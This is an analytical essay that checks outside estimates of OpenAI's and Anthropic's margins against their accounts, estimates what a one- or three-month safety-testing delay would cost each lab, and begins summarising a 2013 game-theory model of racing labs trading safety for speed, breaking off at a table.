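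Other suppliers revealed less. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, guaranteed $29 billion of the debt behind a scheme that buys those chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Broadcom's filing calls the beneficiary "a customer", while its press release names Anthropic. The cloud company CoreWeave announced a contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but did not mention it in its filings. Companies often disclose more in press releases, where they can advertise an important customer, than in filings, where a mistake exposes them to legal trouble.

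Adding up the contracts that name Anthropic would have given a misleading total. Companies must disclose what matters to their own investors, so a small supplier may have to describe a contract that a large supplier can include in a broader total. TeraWulf, a data centre operator, reported its 20-year lease to Anthropic in detail, including the 401 megawatts it covers. Google and Amazon had much bigger arrangements with the lab, but their filings included these only within larger sums. By Cape Fear Advisors' count, 999 filings named Anthropic between January and mid-July 2026, and none gave the size of its two largest computing contracts. Most of the filings came from investment funds with small stakes in the lab.

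## Checking the estimates against audited accounts

Outsiders can now check these estimates against two sets of accounts. OpenAI's audited results for 2024 and 2025 were leaked to Where's Your Ed At. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment on them. Anthropic's prospectus includes audited accounts for 2025, but its 2026 figures are unaudited, as Strauss and O'Reilly note. Most tests of the Anthropic estimates depend on those 2026 figures.

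### OpenAI's accounts

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |
| Operating margin | −237% | −160% |

The press had OpenAI's 2025 revenue almost exactly right, at $13.1 billion. Most headlines about the accounts gave the net loss as $38.5 billion, but the full net loss was $60.35 billion. The smaller figure is the loss attributed to OpenAI's own shareholders, which excludes $21.8 billion attributed to holders of minority interests. Neither figure is much use for estimating the economics of serving models, because convertible notes inflate both.

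Gross margin is harder to reconcile with earlier reports. The Information had reported that it fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the accounts show a rise from 28% to 43%. Marketing rose from 30% of revenue to 44%, which offset nearly all of the gain in gross margin. Cost of revenue and marketing together took 102% of revenue in 2024 and 101% in 2025. OpenAI may have become cheaper to run and spent the savings on advertising and sales staff. It may also have booked more of its serving costs as marketing.

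### Free users and Microsoft's share

Two costs are large enough to explain the gap between 33% and 43%. One is inference for free users, which The Information put at $3.9 billion for 2025. The other is Microsoft's share of revenue, which at 20% would be $2.6 billion. The leaked figures don't show where OpenAI books either cost.

The reported 33% margin implies costs of about $8.8 billion. That total includes the cost of serving free users but can't include Microsoft's share, because inference alone accounts for $8.4 billion. Including or excluding each of these two costs gives four possible margins.

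| OpenAI's 2025 margin | Without Microsoft's share | With Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|
| Without free users' inference | 63% | 43% |
| With free users' inference | 33% | 13% |

The audited margin matches the top right cell. If OpenAI books Microsoft's share as a cost of revenue and free users' inference as marketing, cost of revenue should be $8.8 billion − $3.9 billion + $2.6 billion, or $7.5 billion, which matches the accounts. Both the reported and audited margins would then be correct, differing only in which of the two costs they count. The Information found that other AI companies do book some inference as marketing, and the same practice at OpenAI would help explain why its marketing expense rose fivefold in a year.

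Payments to Microsoft make this explanation less tidy. OpenAI's accounts list them by type of expense.

| OpenAI's 2025 expenses to Microsoft | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.04 |
| Total | 17.21 |

If OpenAI booked all $3.9 billion of free users' inference as marketing, no more than $0.53 billion of it ran on Microsoft's cloud, and other suppliers must have provided the remaining $3.4 billion. That is possible, but it would be odd for a company that bought so much of its other computing from Microsoft.

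The same marketing line is too small to include Microsoft's share of revenue, since even the net payments in Zitron's earlier leak came to $0.87 billion in nine months. Most of the share is therefore probably in cost of revenue, unless OpenAI records it outside these expenses.

A mixed treatment would fit the total too. If Microsoft's share is outside cost of revenue, OpenAI needs to have booked only $1.3 billion of free users' inference elsewhere to arrive at $7.5 billion. In general, for the reported and audited figures to agree,

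free users' inference booked elsewhere = $1.3 billion + Microsoft's share booked as cost of revenue

Anyone quoting the 43% should therefore say that it probably leaves out some of the cost of free users. Counting everything gives 13%, if The Information's inference figures and the 20% share are right. The 13% is probably the better guide to how much ChatGPT as a whole contributes towards research, since OpenAI can't easily stop serving free users or paying Microsoft. The 63% is closer to what OpenAI keeps from an extra dollar of sales to a paying customer, before it pays Microsoft.

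Subtracting every cost except research from OpenAI's revenue gives a loss of $1.7 billion, or 13% of revenue, compared with 26% in 2024. The loss is the same wherever OpenAI booked the cost of serving free users, as long as it wasn't under research. Almost all of the improvement since 2024 came from administrative costs, which grew much more slowly than revenue.

### The leaked cloud bill

Zitron's leak of OpenAI's Azure spending showed $8.67 billion of inference in the first nine months of 2025. In its audited accounts for the whole year, OpenAI booked only $6.57 billion of payments to Microsoft as cost of revenue and marketing combined. At least $2.1 billion of the inference spending in the leak must therefore have been booked as research, unless Microsoft and OpenAI measured inference differently.

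The true amount is probably larger. If the Azure bill for the full year was about $12.3 billion, as the leaked quarterly figures suggest, at least $5.7 billion of it went to research, which would be more than half of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development. Researchers run trained models as well as training new ones, so the two leaks can both be accurate, although Where's Your Ed At took the research payments to be mostly the cost of training.

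The audited accounts don't support the conclusion that OpenAI spent $2 serving customers for every dollar it earned. Even if its entire cost of revenue and marketing expense had gone on serving, with nothing for advertising, sales staff or Microsoft's share, the total would be only $13.2 billion, or $1.01 per dollar of revenue. The lowest serving margin consistent with the accounts is therefore about −1%, unless OpenAI booked the cost of serving customers as research, which the auditors would have had to accept.

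The error came from both the cost and revenue figures. Zitron's inference cost included spending that OpenAI books as research, which is a difference of definition. The revenue figure was a minimum, far below actual revenue, and using it as an estimate was a factual error.

### A floor under Anthropic's serving margin

Anthropic reports compute and infrastructure as a single expense, which covers training as well as serving (Lorica). Sacra warns that dividing revenue by this expense doesn't give a gross margin. It does, however, put a floor under the serving margin. Let R be revenue, C all compute and S the part of it that serves customers. Since S can't be larger than C,

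serving margin = 1 − S/R ≥ 1 − C/R

In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense, so the serving margin was at least 1 − 1/2.08, or 52%. In the third quarter, the ratio was 1.72, so the margin was at least 42%.

| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute | Minimum serving margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
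| First quarter | 4.73 | 3.39 | $1.40 | 28% |
| Second quarter | 11.56 | 5.56 | $2.08 | 52% |
| Third quarter | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 | 42% |

The floor holds even if Anthropic's free users count as a serving cost, because the total already includes their compute. But a serving margin subtracts only compute, not customer support, payment processing, the engineers who keep the service running, or the cloud marketplaces' cut. Marketplaces handled 48% of revenue in the first half of the year, according to Lorica. If they all kept 16 cents of each dollar, as Amazon and Google did in 2025, their cut was about 8% of total revenue. Subtracting it lowers the second-quarter floor to 44% and the third-quarter floor to about 34%.

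The real serving margin depends on how much of the compute went to customers, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

| Share of compute that served customers | Serving margin, second quarter | Serving margin, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 42% |
| 80% | 62% | 53% |
| 60% | 71% | 65% |
| 40% | 81% | 77% |

The last row roughly follows Epoch AI's estimated 2025 split of $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for training. Anthropic's accounts let us check the sum. Compute and infrastructure cost $4.38 billion in the first nine months of 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives fourth-quarter revenue of 67 to 69 cents per dollar of compute, which implies about $3 billion more. The year's total was therefore about $7.4 billion, so Epoch AI's $6.8 billion was about 8% too low. That is good for an outside estimate, though it doesn't show that the split was right.

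This method was useless for 2025. Anthropic's compute cost far more than its $4.6 billion of revenue, so the floor on its serving margin was about −60%, while Epoch AI's inference estimate implies a margin of 41%. The floor became informative only when revenue outgrew research costs.

Estimates based on chips and megawatts put Anthropic's margin at 70% to 80%. A 70% margin would require serving to have used 62% of compute in the second quarter and 52% in the third. An 80% margin would require 42% and 34%. All of these shares are plausible, so the accounts are consistent with the estimates but don't confirm them. The economist Brad DeLong, reconstructing SemiAnalysis' reasoning from its published work, describes a rise in Anthropic's inference margin from about 38% to over 70% within a year.

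Some pessimistic claims are inconsistent with the audited accounts. Anthropic can't have been losing money on serving as a whole in 2026, even if some customers cost more than they paid. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, suggested in June that high-volume customers who buy metered access might yield margins of only 15% to 25%. That range can't apply to metered sales in general. Metered sales brought in 79% of revenue over the nine months, and if their margin had been 25% in the second quarter, subscriptions would have needed a margin above 100% to bring the overall margin to 52%.

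The fall in the floor from 52% to 42% doesn't mean serving became less profitable by the same amount. Anthropic may have used more of its third-quarter compute for research. It also spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, at a premium over long-term prices. If that premium was 50%, the same capacity would have cost $1.7 billion less at long-term prices, and the floor would have stayed at 52%. The filing, as quoted by Rijo, says only that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more", so the real premium could be higher or lower.

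The change between quarters is a better guide to the cost of an extra dollar of sales than the average is. From the first quarter to the second, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute costs by $2.2 billion, or 32 cents per added dollar. From the second to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents per added dollar. Some of that compute was for research, and some may have been for customers who arrived later. Still, growth was much more expensive in the third quarter. The fat-margin argument about racing depends on how much a lab keeps from the business it wins, so it may have been weaker then than a 42% floor suggests.

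These ratios will also become harder to compare. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as capacity arrived. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly say the accounts treat these leases more like an investment in equipment. Part of the cost of such a lease can appear as interest, which operating profit excludes, so the compute ratio could improve even if Anthropic pays the same price per chip.

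### Estimates and outcomes

The GPT-5 study by Sevilla and colleagues put gross margin at about 50% in its first version and about 30% after the March correction. Much of the difference comes from how each version defined gross margin. The first version treated some of the free users' compute as marketing, so its estimate falls between the 63% and 33% that can be calculated from OpenAI's accounts without Microsoft's share. The revised version counted free users' compute in full, and its estimate came close to 33%, the press figure it was based on.

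The outside estimate of research spending for 2025 was too low, at $15 billion compared with $19.2 billion in the audited accounts. It included $8.3 billion for research compute, but Microsoft alone received $10.6 billion under that heading.

The correction makes GPT-5's finances look worse. If 29% of the year's research spending fell between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, developing GPT-5 cost $5.6 billion. At the audited gross margin, its $6.1 billion of revenue produced a gross profit of $2.6 billion. Even a 63% margin would have produced $3.8 billion, which is still less than the development cost. The study's main conclusion, that GPT-5 did not earn back its research costs while it was the leading model, holds even though both of the numbers it compared were wrong.

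The study also estimated an operating margin before research of −5%, or about −25% after deducting Microsoft's share. OpenAI's figure for the whole year, which should also account for that share, was −13%. The researchers were somewhat too pessimistic, though the two figures cover different periods and the researchers' range was wide.

In a June 2026 note for PitchBook, *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, Rolfes estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at 44% by subtracting a projected 56 cents of compute from each dollar of revenue. Compute actually cost 48 cents per dollar, so the same calculation gives 52%, eight points above the forecast. Neither figure is a true gross margin, because the compute figure included training and left out other costs of revenue. Rolfes argued that a gross margin below 35% would cut Anthropic's fair value by 70% to 81%, but a margin that includes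 training costs could fall below that line simply because the lab had started training a bigger model.

Rolfes also proposed a test for the third quarter, when the SpaceX contract would reach its full price. The improvement was structural if compute spending per dollar of revenue kept falling, and the second quarter had been "a timing artifact" if it rose. Spending rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue to 58. This supports the suspicion that the second-quarter figure made Anthropic's economics look better than they were, but 58 cents was still well below the first quarter's 72 cents, so most of the improvement remained.

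SemiAnalysis made the boldest forecast in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). Whether it came true depends on how profit is defined. Under standard accounting rules, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, so the forecast was wrong. The company's adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin, so on that measure the forecast was right but low by more than half. Adding back only the $2.0 billion charge for donation matching, which a forecaster in July could easily have missed, gives a profit of $1.4 billion.

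Agreement with a press report is a weaker test of a model than agreement with accounts. Brookhart and colleagues used the weaker test when they wrote that a Wall Street Journal article on Anthropic's finances confirmed the accuracy of their model. Press figures were still wrong days before the company published its own. On 28 October Mowshowitz relayed a Bloomberg report that put the third-quarter adjusted margin at 11%. Five days later the amended filing put it at 15%, on slightly higher revenue. The projections for the second quarter had been further off, showing an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, when the outcome was $974 million on $11.6 billion. If the $559 million excluded stock pay, as Rolfes understood, it should be compared with an adjusted profit of about $2.2 billion.

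| Estimate | Figure in the accounts, or derived from them | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 gross margin of about 50% (Sevilla and colleagues, first version) | 43% for OpenAI in 2025 | Definition: treatment of free users and Microsoft |
| GPT-5 gross margin of about 30% (Sevilla and colleagues, revised) | 43% for OpenAI in 2025 | Definition: 33% with free users and without Microsoft's share |
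| OpenAI research spending of $15 billion in 2025 (Sevilla and colleagues) | $19.2 billion | Fact: 22% too low |
| OpenAI inference at $2 per dollar of revenue (Zitron) | At most $1.01 | Both: research use in the cost, and revenue far too low |
| Anthropic compute of $6.8 billion in 2025 (Epoch AI) | About $7.4 billion | Fact: 8% too low |
| Anthropic second-quarter gross margin of 44% (Rolfes) | 52% by the same calculation | Fact: costs below projection. The label was also wrong |
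| Anthropic third-quarter profit above $1 billion (Brookhart and colleagues) | Operating loss of $567 million, adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion | Definition, plus an unexpected charge |
| Anthropic third-quarter adjusted margin of 11% (Bloomberg, relayed by Mowshowitz) | 15% | Fact, unless Bloomberg's source made different adjustments |

Estimates of total spending matched the audited accounts better than estimates of margins did. The factual errors in yearly spending were 8% and 22%, far smaller than the error in a calculation from chip prices and throughput, which can be off by a factor of four. The margins differed mostly because people included different costs. An outsider who knows a lab's total spending can therefore say quite reliably how much money the lab needs, but not how much it makes on each customer.

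### Is Anthropic profitable?

The same months can show a profit or a loss, depending on the measure used. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that gives three measures for the first half of 2026: a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million, and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion.

| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
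|---|---|---|---|
| Net result | −80.7 | −23.3 | −104.0 |
| Operating result | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Adjusted operating result | +1.6 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Cash from operations | +3.9 | +2.7 | +6.6 |

Mowshowitz states flatly that Anthropic is profitable, arguing that its operations brought in cash during the first half and that the enormous net loss came from revaluing notes that had in effect already turned into shares. This is a good answer to anyone who cites the net loss, but it doesn't settle whether the adjusted profit or the operating loss is the better measure of the business.

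Anthropic's adjusted profit excludes stock pay and donated shares. These came to about $3.1 billion in the third quarter, based on the difference between the adjusted profit and the operating loss. The donation match was $2.0 billion, and most of the remaining $1.1 billion or so was presumably stock pay. Rolfes had guessed in June that stock pay would cost between $500 million and $1.5 billion a quarter. He had also warned that the company might be making an operating loss once stock pay was included, which turned out to be wrong for the second quarter.

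Leaving stock pay out of the cost of running the business is hard to justify. Employees accept shares in place of salary, and without the shares Anthropic would have to pay more cash or lose some staff to rivals. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each new share makes theirs a smaller part of the company. But stock pay uses no cash, so it doesn't reduce what the lab can spend this quarter on chips, staff or testing. Someone deciding what Anthropic is worth should therefore count stock pay, while someone asking whether it could afford to hold back a model for a month should look mainly at cash.

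The donation match is easier to leave out, since its size has little to do with the cost of selling Claude. Adding back only that charge turns the third-quarter loss into a profit of 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that a surge in computing costs pushed the company back into a loss. Those costs did reduce the adjusted margin from 19% to 15%, but without the donation charge, operating profit would still have risen by almost half.

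A different objection is about the timing of Anthropic's first operating profit. It came in the second quarter of 2026, a few months before an expected share sale, while Anthropic was paying SpaceX a reduced fee for computing. Rolfes acknowledged that this could look suspicious. The full fee for May and June would have been $2.5 billion, so a discount of more than 39% would account for the entire $974 million profit. However, the fee may have been lower at the start of the contract only because some of the capacity had not yet arrived, in which case the reduction wasn't a subsidy.

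DeLong had heard that Anthropic was buying whatever spare capacity it could find to make its finances look better before the sale, but didn't think the profit came mainly from playing with non-standard measures. Buying capacity at short notice could raise revenue, but in the third quarter it also lowered the adjusted margin, which makes it an unlikely way to impress investors who care about margins.

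The cash figures also have weaknesses. Strauss and O'Reilly calculate that over the nine months, $2.4 billion of interest on cash and investments more than covered the operating loss. That interest came from money investors had already put in. Cash from operations also leaves out equipment purchases, which were only $482 million in the first half. Tully subtracts them to get free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, but expects much heavier capital spending as Anthropic buys more of its own chips.

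The two labs' margins should be compared with stock compensation either included for both or excluded for both. OpenAI's operating margin of −160% presumably includes the stock it gives employees, which press reports put at $6 billion for 2025. Removing all of that would raise the margin to about −114%. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% should be compared with the −114%, and its operating margin of −3% with the −160%. The comparison still mixes a full year of OpenAI's results with a later quarter of Anthropic's, when both companies were growing fast.

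## What a delay would cost a lab

If a lab's safety team asks for another month of testing on a finished new model, the lab keeps paying for its chips that month and may lose some customers to a rival with a newer model. The lab's margin is a poor guide to the harm, which depends more on how quickly an older model loses revenue once rivals improve, how much compute the lab must pay for regardless of sales, and how long its cash would last.

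### How quickly revenue moves to newer models

Lorica traced 80% of third-quarter revenue to Anthropic's newest models. Many of those customers had moved from one Claude model to the next and would have kept using the older one for a while if Anthropic had released nothing, so a six-month delay wouldn't necessarily cost a lab 80% of its sales.

Older models' revenue fell more slowly than their share of sales. If they brought in less than 20% of the quarter's $17.0 billion, they earned less than $3.4 billion. Two quarters earlier, the same models had earned nearly all of Anthropic's $4.7 billion. Their revenue therefore fell by at least 28% in six months, or about 5% a month, while their share fell by about 24% a month. The rates differ because Anthropic was growing fast and most of the new spending went to new models.

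Neither rate measures how much business a lab loses to rivals. OpenAI's autumn results come closer to measuring that. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The report attributed this partly to customers' poor opinion of GPT-6.2. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts GPT-6.2's share of developers' spending at 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage.

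But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so the release can't explain why revenue was already flat in October. The plan may also have been too optimistic. Taken at face value, a 20% shortfall after two months means OpenAI fell behind its plan by about 10% a month. Sales stopped growing but didn't shrink. Anthropic's growth also slowed sharply in the third quarter, when Mowshowitz thought its models had become weaker relative to OpenAI's, but its revenue still rose 47%.

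Customers can leave quickly because many already use both OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacra reports that businesses shift work between the two as new releases change which model is best for a task. A lab can also win these customers back more easily with its next release. Losses that have other causes may last longer. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, and a better Claude model wouldn't remove that reason for leaving.

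### Payments a lab can't put off

Anthropic's compute commitments rose from $895.4 billion in its filing of 2 November 2026 to $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The calculations below use the earlier filing, which shows $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September.

Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how much it sells, so it has tried to get commitments from its customers too, by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend (Kahn). At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which equals less than eleven weeks of sales, or a fifth of the year's compute payments.

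Before the share sale, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity, including $14.8 billion of unused credit. Dividing that by the payments due in the first year gives

$146.6 billion / $69.8 billion a year = 2.1 years

This assumes that Anthropic sells nothing, has no other costs, and owes the same amount in the second year as in the first. The last assumption is too optimistic. Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion of its commitments before 2031, which leaves $377.7 billion for the 39 months after September 2027, or about $116 billion a year. If it spreads those payments evenly, the money lasts about 20 months.

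Anthropic then received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares on the same terms, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That money extends the 20 months to 32.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company chooses how much compute to buy based on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If the forecasts are sound, there is about a one in ten chance that revenue will fall short of that scenario. But he said this before most of the present commitments existed, and outsiders can't see whether Anthropic has kept to the rule.

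### A delay of one month and of three

A rough calculation needs the lab's monthly revenue R, the share of that revenue a it loses for each month of delay, and the length of the delay d in months. Suppose customers drift away steadily during the delay and come back at the same speed once the lab releases its model. The shortfall rises from zero to a × d and falls back to zero over an equal period, so

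lost revenue = R × a × d²

If the customers who left stay away for a year after the release, the loss is much larger:

lost revenue = R × a × d × (d / 2 + 12)

Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter. The table uses the three rates from above: 5% a month for the fall in older models' revenue, 10% for OpenAI's shortfall against its plan, and 24% for the fall in older models' share of sales. The 24% rate is an extreme case, in which every customer who moved to a newer Claude model would otherwise have gone to a rival.

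| Revenue lost per month of delay | One month, customers return | Three months, customers return | One month, customers stay away | Three months, customers stay away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.3 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 10% | $0.6 billion | $5.1 billion | $7.1 billion | $22.9 billion |
| 24% | $1.4 billion | $12.2 billion | $17.0 billion | $54.9 billion |

At 10% a month, a one-month delay followed by a full recovery costs about as much as the $600 million in third-quarter revenue that Anthropic lost to price cuts and discounts. A three-month delay costs $5.1 billion, nine times as much, because more customers leave and they take longer to return. That is twice the company's adjusted operating profit for the quarter but only 3.5% of its liquidity before the share sale.

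The table shows lost revenue, but the loss of cash could be smaller. Anthropic can't cancel most of its long-term capacity, but it was renting $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter and could rent less if customers left. If serving those customers took 35 cents of compute per dollar of sales, and Anthropic saved all of it, it would lose $3.3 billion in cash on $5.1 billion of lost revenue. A lab with no short-term contracts would save almost nothing.

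The table also assumes that revenue would otherwise stay level. For a growing lab, a late release may also delay all later growth. At the third quarter's growth rate, Anthropic would take in $24.9 billion the next quarter. A one-month delay in growth would cost it $3.0 billion of that, and a three-month delay would cost $7.9 billion. Anthropic expects growth to slow, so these figures are probably too high.

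The least certain number is a, which depends on what rivals do that month. An extra month of testing costs close to nothing if no competitor releases anything, because customers have little reason to leave, but it could be very expensive if a rival launches a clearly better model in the second week. The pressure to hurry is therefore likely to be strongest when a lab expects a rival's launch, even though the lab's accounts look the same as they did a month earlier.

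Shareholders could lose far more in share value than the company loses in sales. Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, roughly 19 times Sacra's $80 billion estimate of its annualized revenue in October. If investors kept to that multiple, a lasting 10% loss of revenue would take $150 billion off the company's value, against $7.1 billion of lost sales in the first year or so. Anthropic could still raise money easily, since raising another $100 billion would mean selling 7.4% of the company instead of 6.7%. But its founders and staff own shares, so they have a personal reason to dislike a delay that the company could comfortably afford.

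### If sales fall or investors stay away

A harsher test is to assume that nobody lends to Anthropic or buys its shares again. In the third quarter, its costs other than compute, stock pay and donated shares were about $4.6 billion. The next table holds those costs constant, follows the payment schedule above, and assumes that Anthropic can't cancel or postpone any commitment. It shows how many months after the end of September 2026 the money would run out.

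| Revenue compared with the third quarter of 2026 | Without the share sale | With the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35 months | Beyond 2030 |
| Down by a quarter | 28 months | 45 months |
| Down by half | 23 months | 37 months |
| None | 17 months | 28 months |

Lenders might withdraw the credit line in a crisis, which would shorten these times by one to three months. Even so, Anthropic could lose half its revenue and all access to new money and still pay its bills until the second half of 2029, so a three-month delay would not bankrupt it.

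But flat sales would not be enough in the long run. From October 2027, compute commitments and other costs come to about $134 billion a year, almost twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter. The company told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. So it has most reason to fear a delay that ends its growth, because it would then need investors' money when they had become doubtful.

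Anthropic went ahead with its share sale despite the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, attributes the fall to worries about spending and about tougher regulation after the Democrats won the US midterm elections. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The company ended up selling 1,103 million at $83. Investors had still become more cautious, since people had first expected a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*.

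OpenAI had a much harder time in the same market, where investors were still funding labs but choosing between them. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut this to up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and by early December it had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time.

This is the best evidence that a lab can lose its funding by falling behind a rival. But OpenAI was also losing far more money and disclosing far less, so the effect of falling behind is hard to isolate. An operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter would have worried investors even if customers had loved GPT-6.2.

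Both labs also depend on money from their own suppliers. The buyers in Anthropic's $26.0 billion private sale included Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and NVIDIA. Of the $110 billion announced in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), $50 billion came from Amazon and $30 billion from NVIDIA. In August, NVIDIA also agreed to back the first phase of a data centre project for OpenAI with up to $105 billion (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026)).

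Suppliers are likely to run short of spare money at the same time as the labs do. On the day the report of OpenAI's flat revenue spread, shares in NVIDIA fell 8% and shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 12%, though a Senate hearing the day before had also hurt NVIDIA. But a supplier that has built data centres for one lab would lose a lot if that lab failed, so it might prefer to accept late payment. In that case, the survival times in the table are too short.

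### The same calculation for OpenAI

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026)). A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At the 2027 rate, that would last

$130 billion / $40 billion a year = 3.25 years

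The result can't be compared with Anthropic's 2.1 years, because Anthropic's figure compares its liquidity with its compute payments and assumes no revenue. OpenAI's $40 billion is the loss it expects after counting its revenue, which it forecasts will triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*). If revenue is 20% below that forecast and OpenAI cuts no spending, it uses up $61 billion in the year, and $130 billion lasts about 26 months. If revenue stays at November's $50 billion, it uses up $95 billion and the money lasts 16 months.

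OpenAI would surely cut some spending before then, but outsiders can't tell how much it is free to cut. It has contracted to spend $138 billion with Amazon over eight years and $250 billion with Microsoft, but has published no timetable for the Microsoft spending. It has also contracted for six gigawatts of capacity from Oracle, most of it still under development (鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*). Outsiders don't know how much of this falls due in the next twelve months, the figure the Anthropic calculation starts from.

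Press reports give large totals instead. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion, and a presentation in July put it at $856 billion (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Both figures are for planned spending, some of which OpenAI could still change, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's $895 billion of signed commitments. It is also unclear whether the $130 billion is all cash or includes money that investors have promised but not yet paid.

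The revenue figure is a little more reliable. OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by its own method, and in September it gave investors a figure almost $20 billion lower than the one it had given a month before. But third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, and had grown by about 50% from the previous quarter. If $40 billion was the annual rate in the middle of the quarter, another half-quarter of growth at that pace gives $40 billion × √1.5, or $49 billion, which is close to the reported $50 billion.

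At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $4.2 billion a month. If it lost 10% of that for each month of delay and the customers returned, a one-month delay would cost $0.4 billion and a three-month delay $3.8 billion. If the customers stayed away for a year, those delays would cost $5.2 billion and $16.9 billion. OpenAI could pay for any of these from $130 billion, if that money is available. The estimate might be too high for ChatGPT's 100 million paying users, who may be slower to switch than developers who pay by the token.

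These amounts understate OpenAI's vulnerability because it needs to raise new money. The July presentation projected that OpenAI would use up $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting this year's $45 billion leaves $233 billion, so OpenAI has to find about $100 billion beyond what it holds, even if everything else goes to plan. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and it hopes to sell shares to the public in 2027. A disappointing quarter just before that sale could cost it more than the loss of customers itself.

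## What economic theory says about margins and racing

OpenAI and Anthropic could each pay for a three-month delay but may still decide against it. Economists study that decision with formal models of racing. Recent papers on AI labs often draw on a 2013 model that does not include money.

### A race without money

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with reducing safety.

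Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Suppose both choose s = 0.5, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, or 0.5, so the team gains 0.005. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one point likelier to fail, which costs it 0.5 × 0.01, also 0.005. Neither team has a reason to move, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. In general, each team chooses

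s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose e = 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. It can choose s = 0.6 without losing the race. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would give it a less than 30% chance of a success worth 1, or an expected value below 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or an expected value of 0.3. With a lead of 0.1, the leader could choose a safety level of only 0.2 without being overtaken.

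The formulas give these chances of a disaster when µ = 1.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
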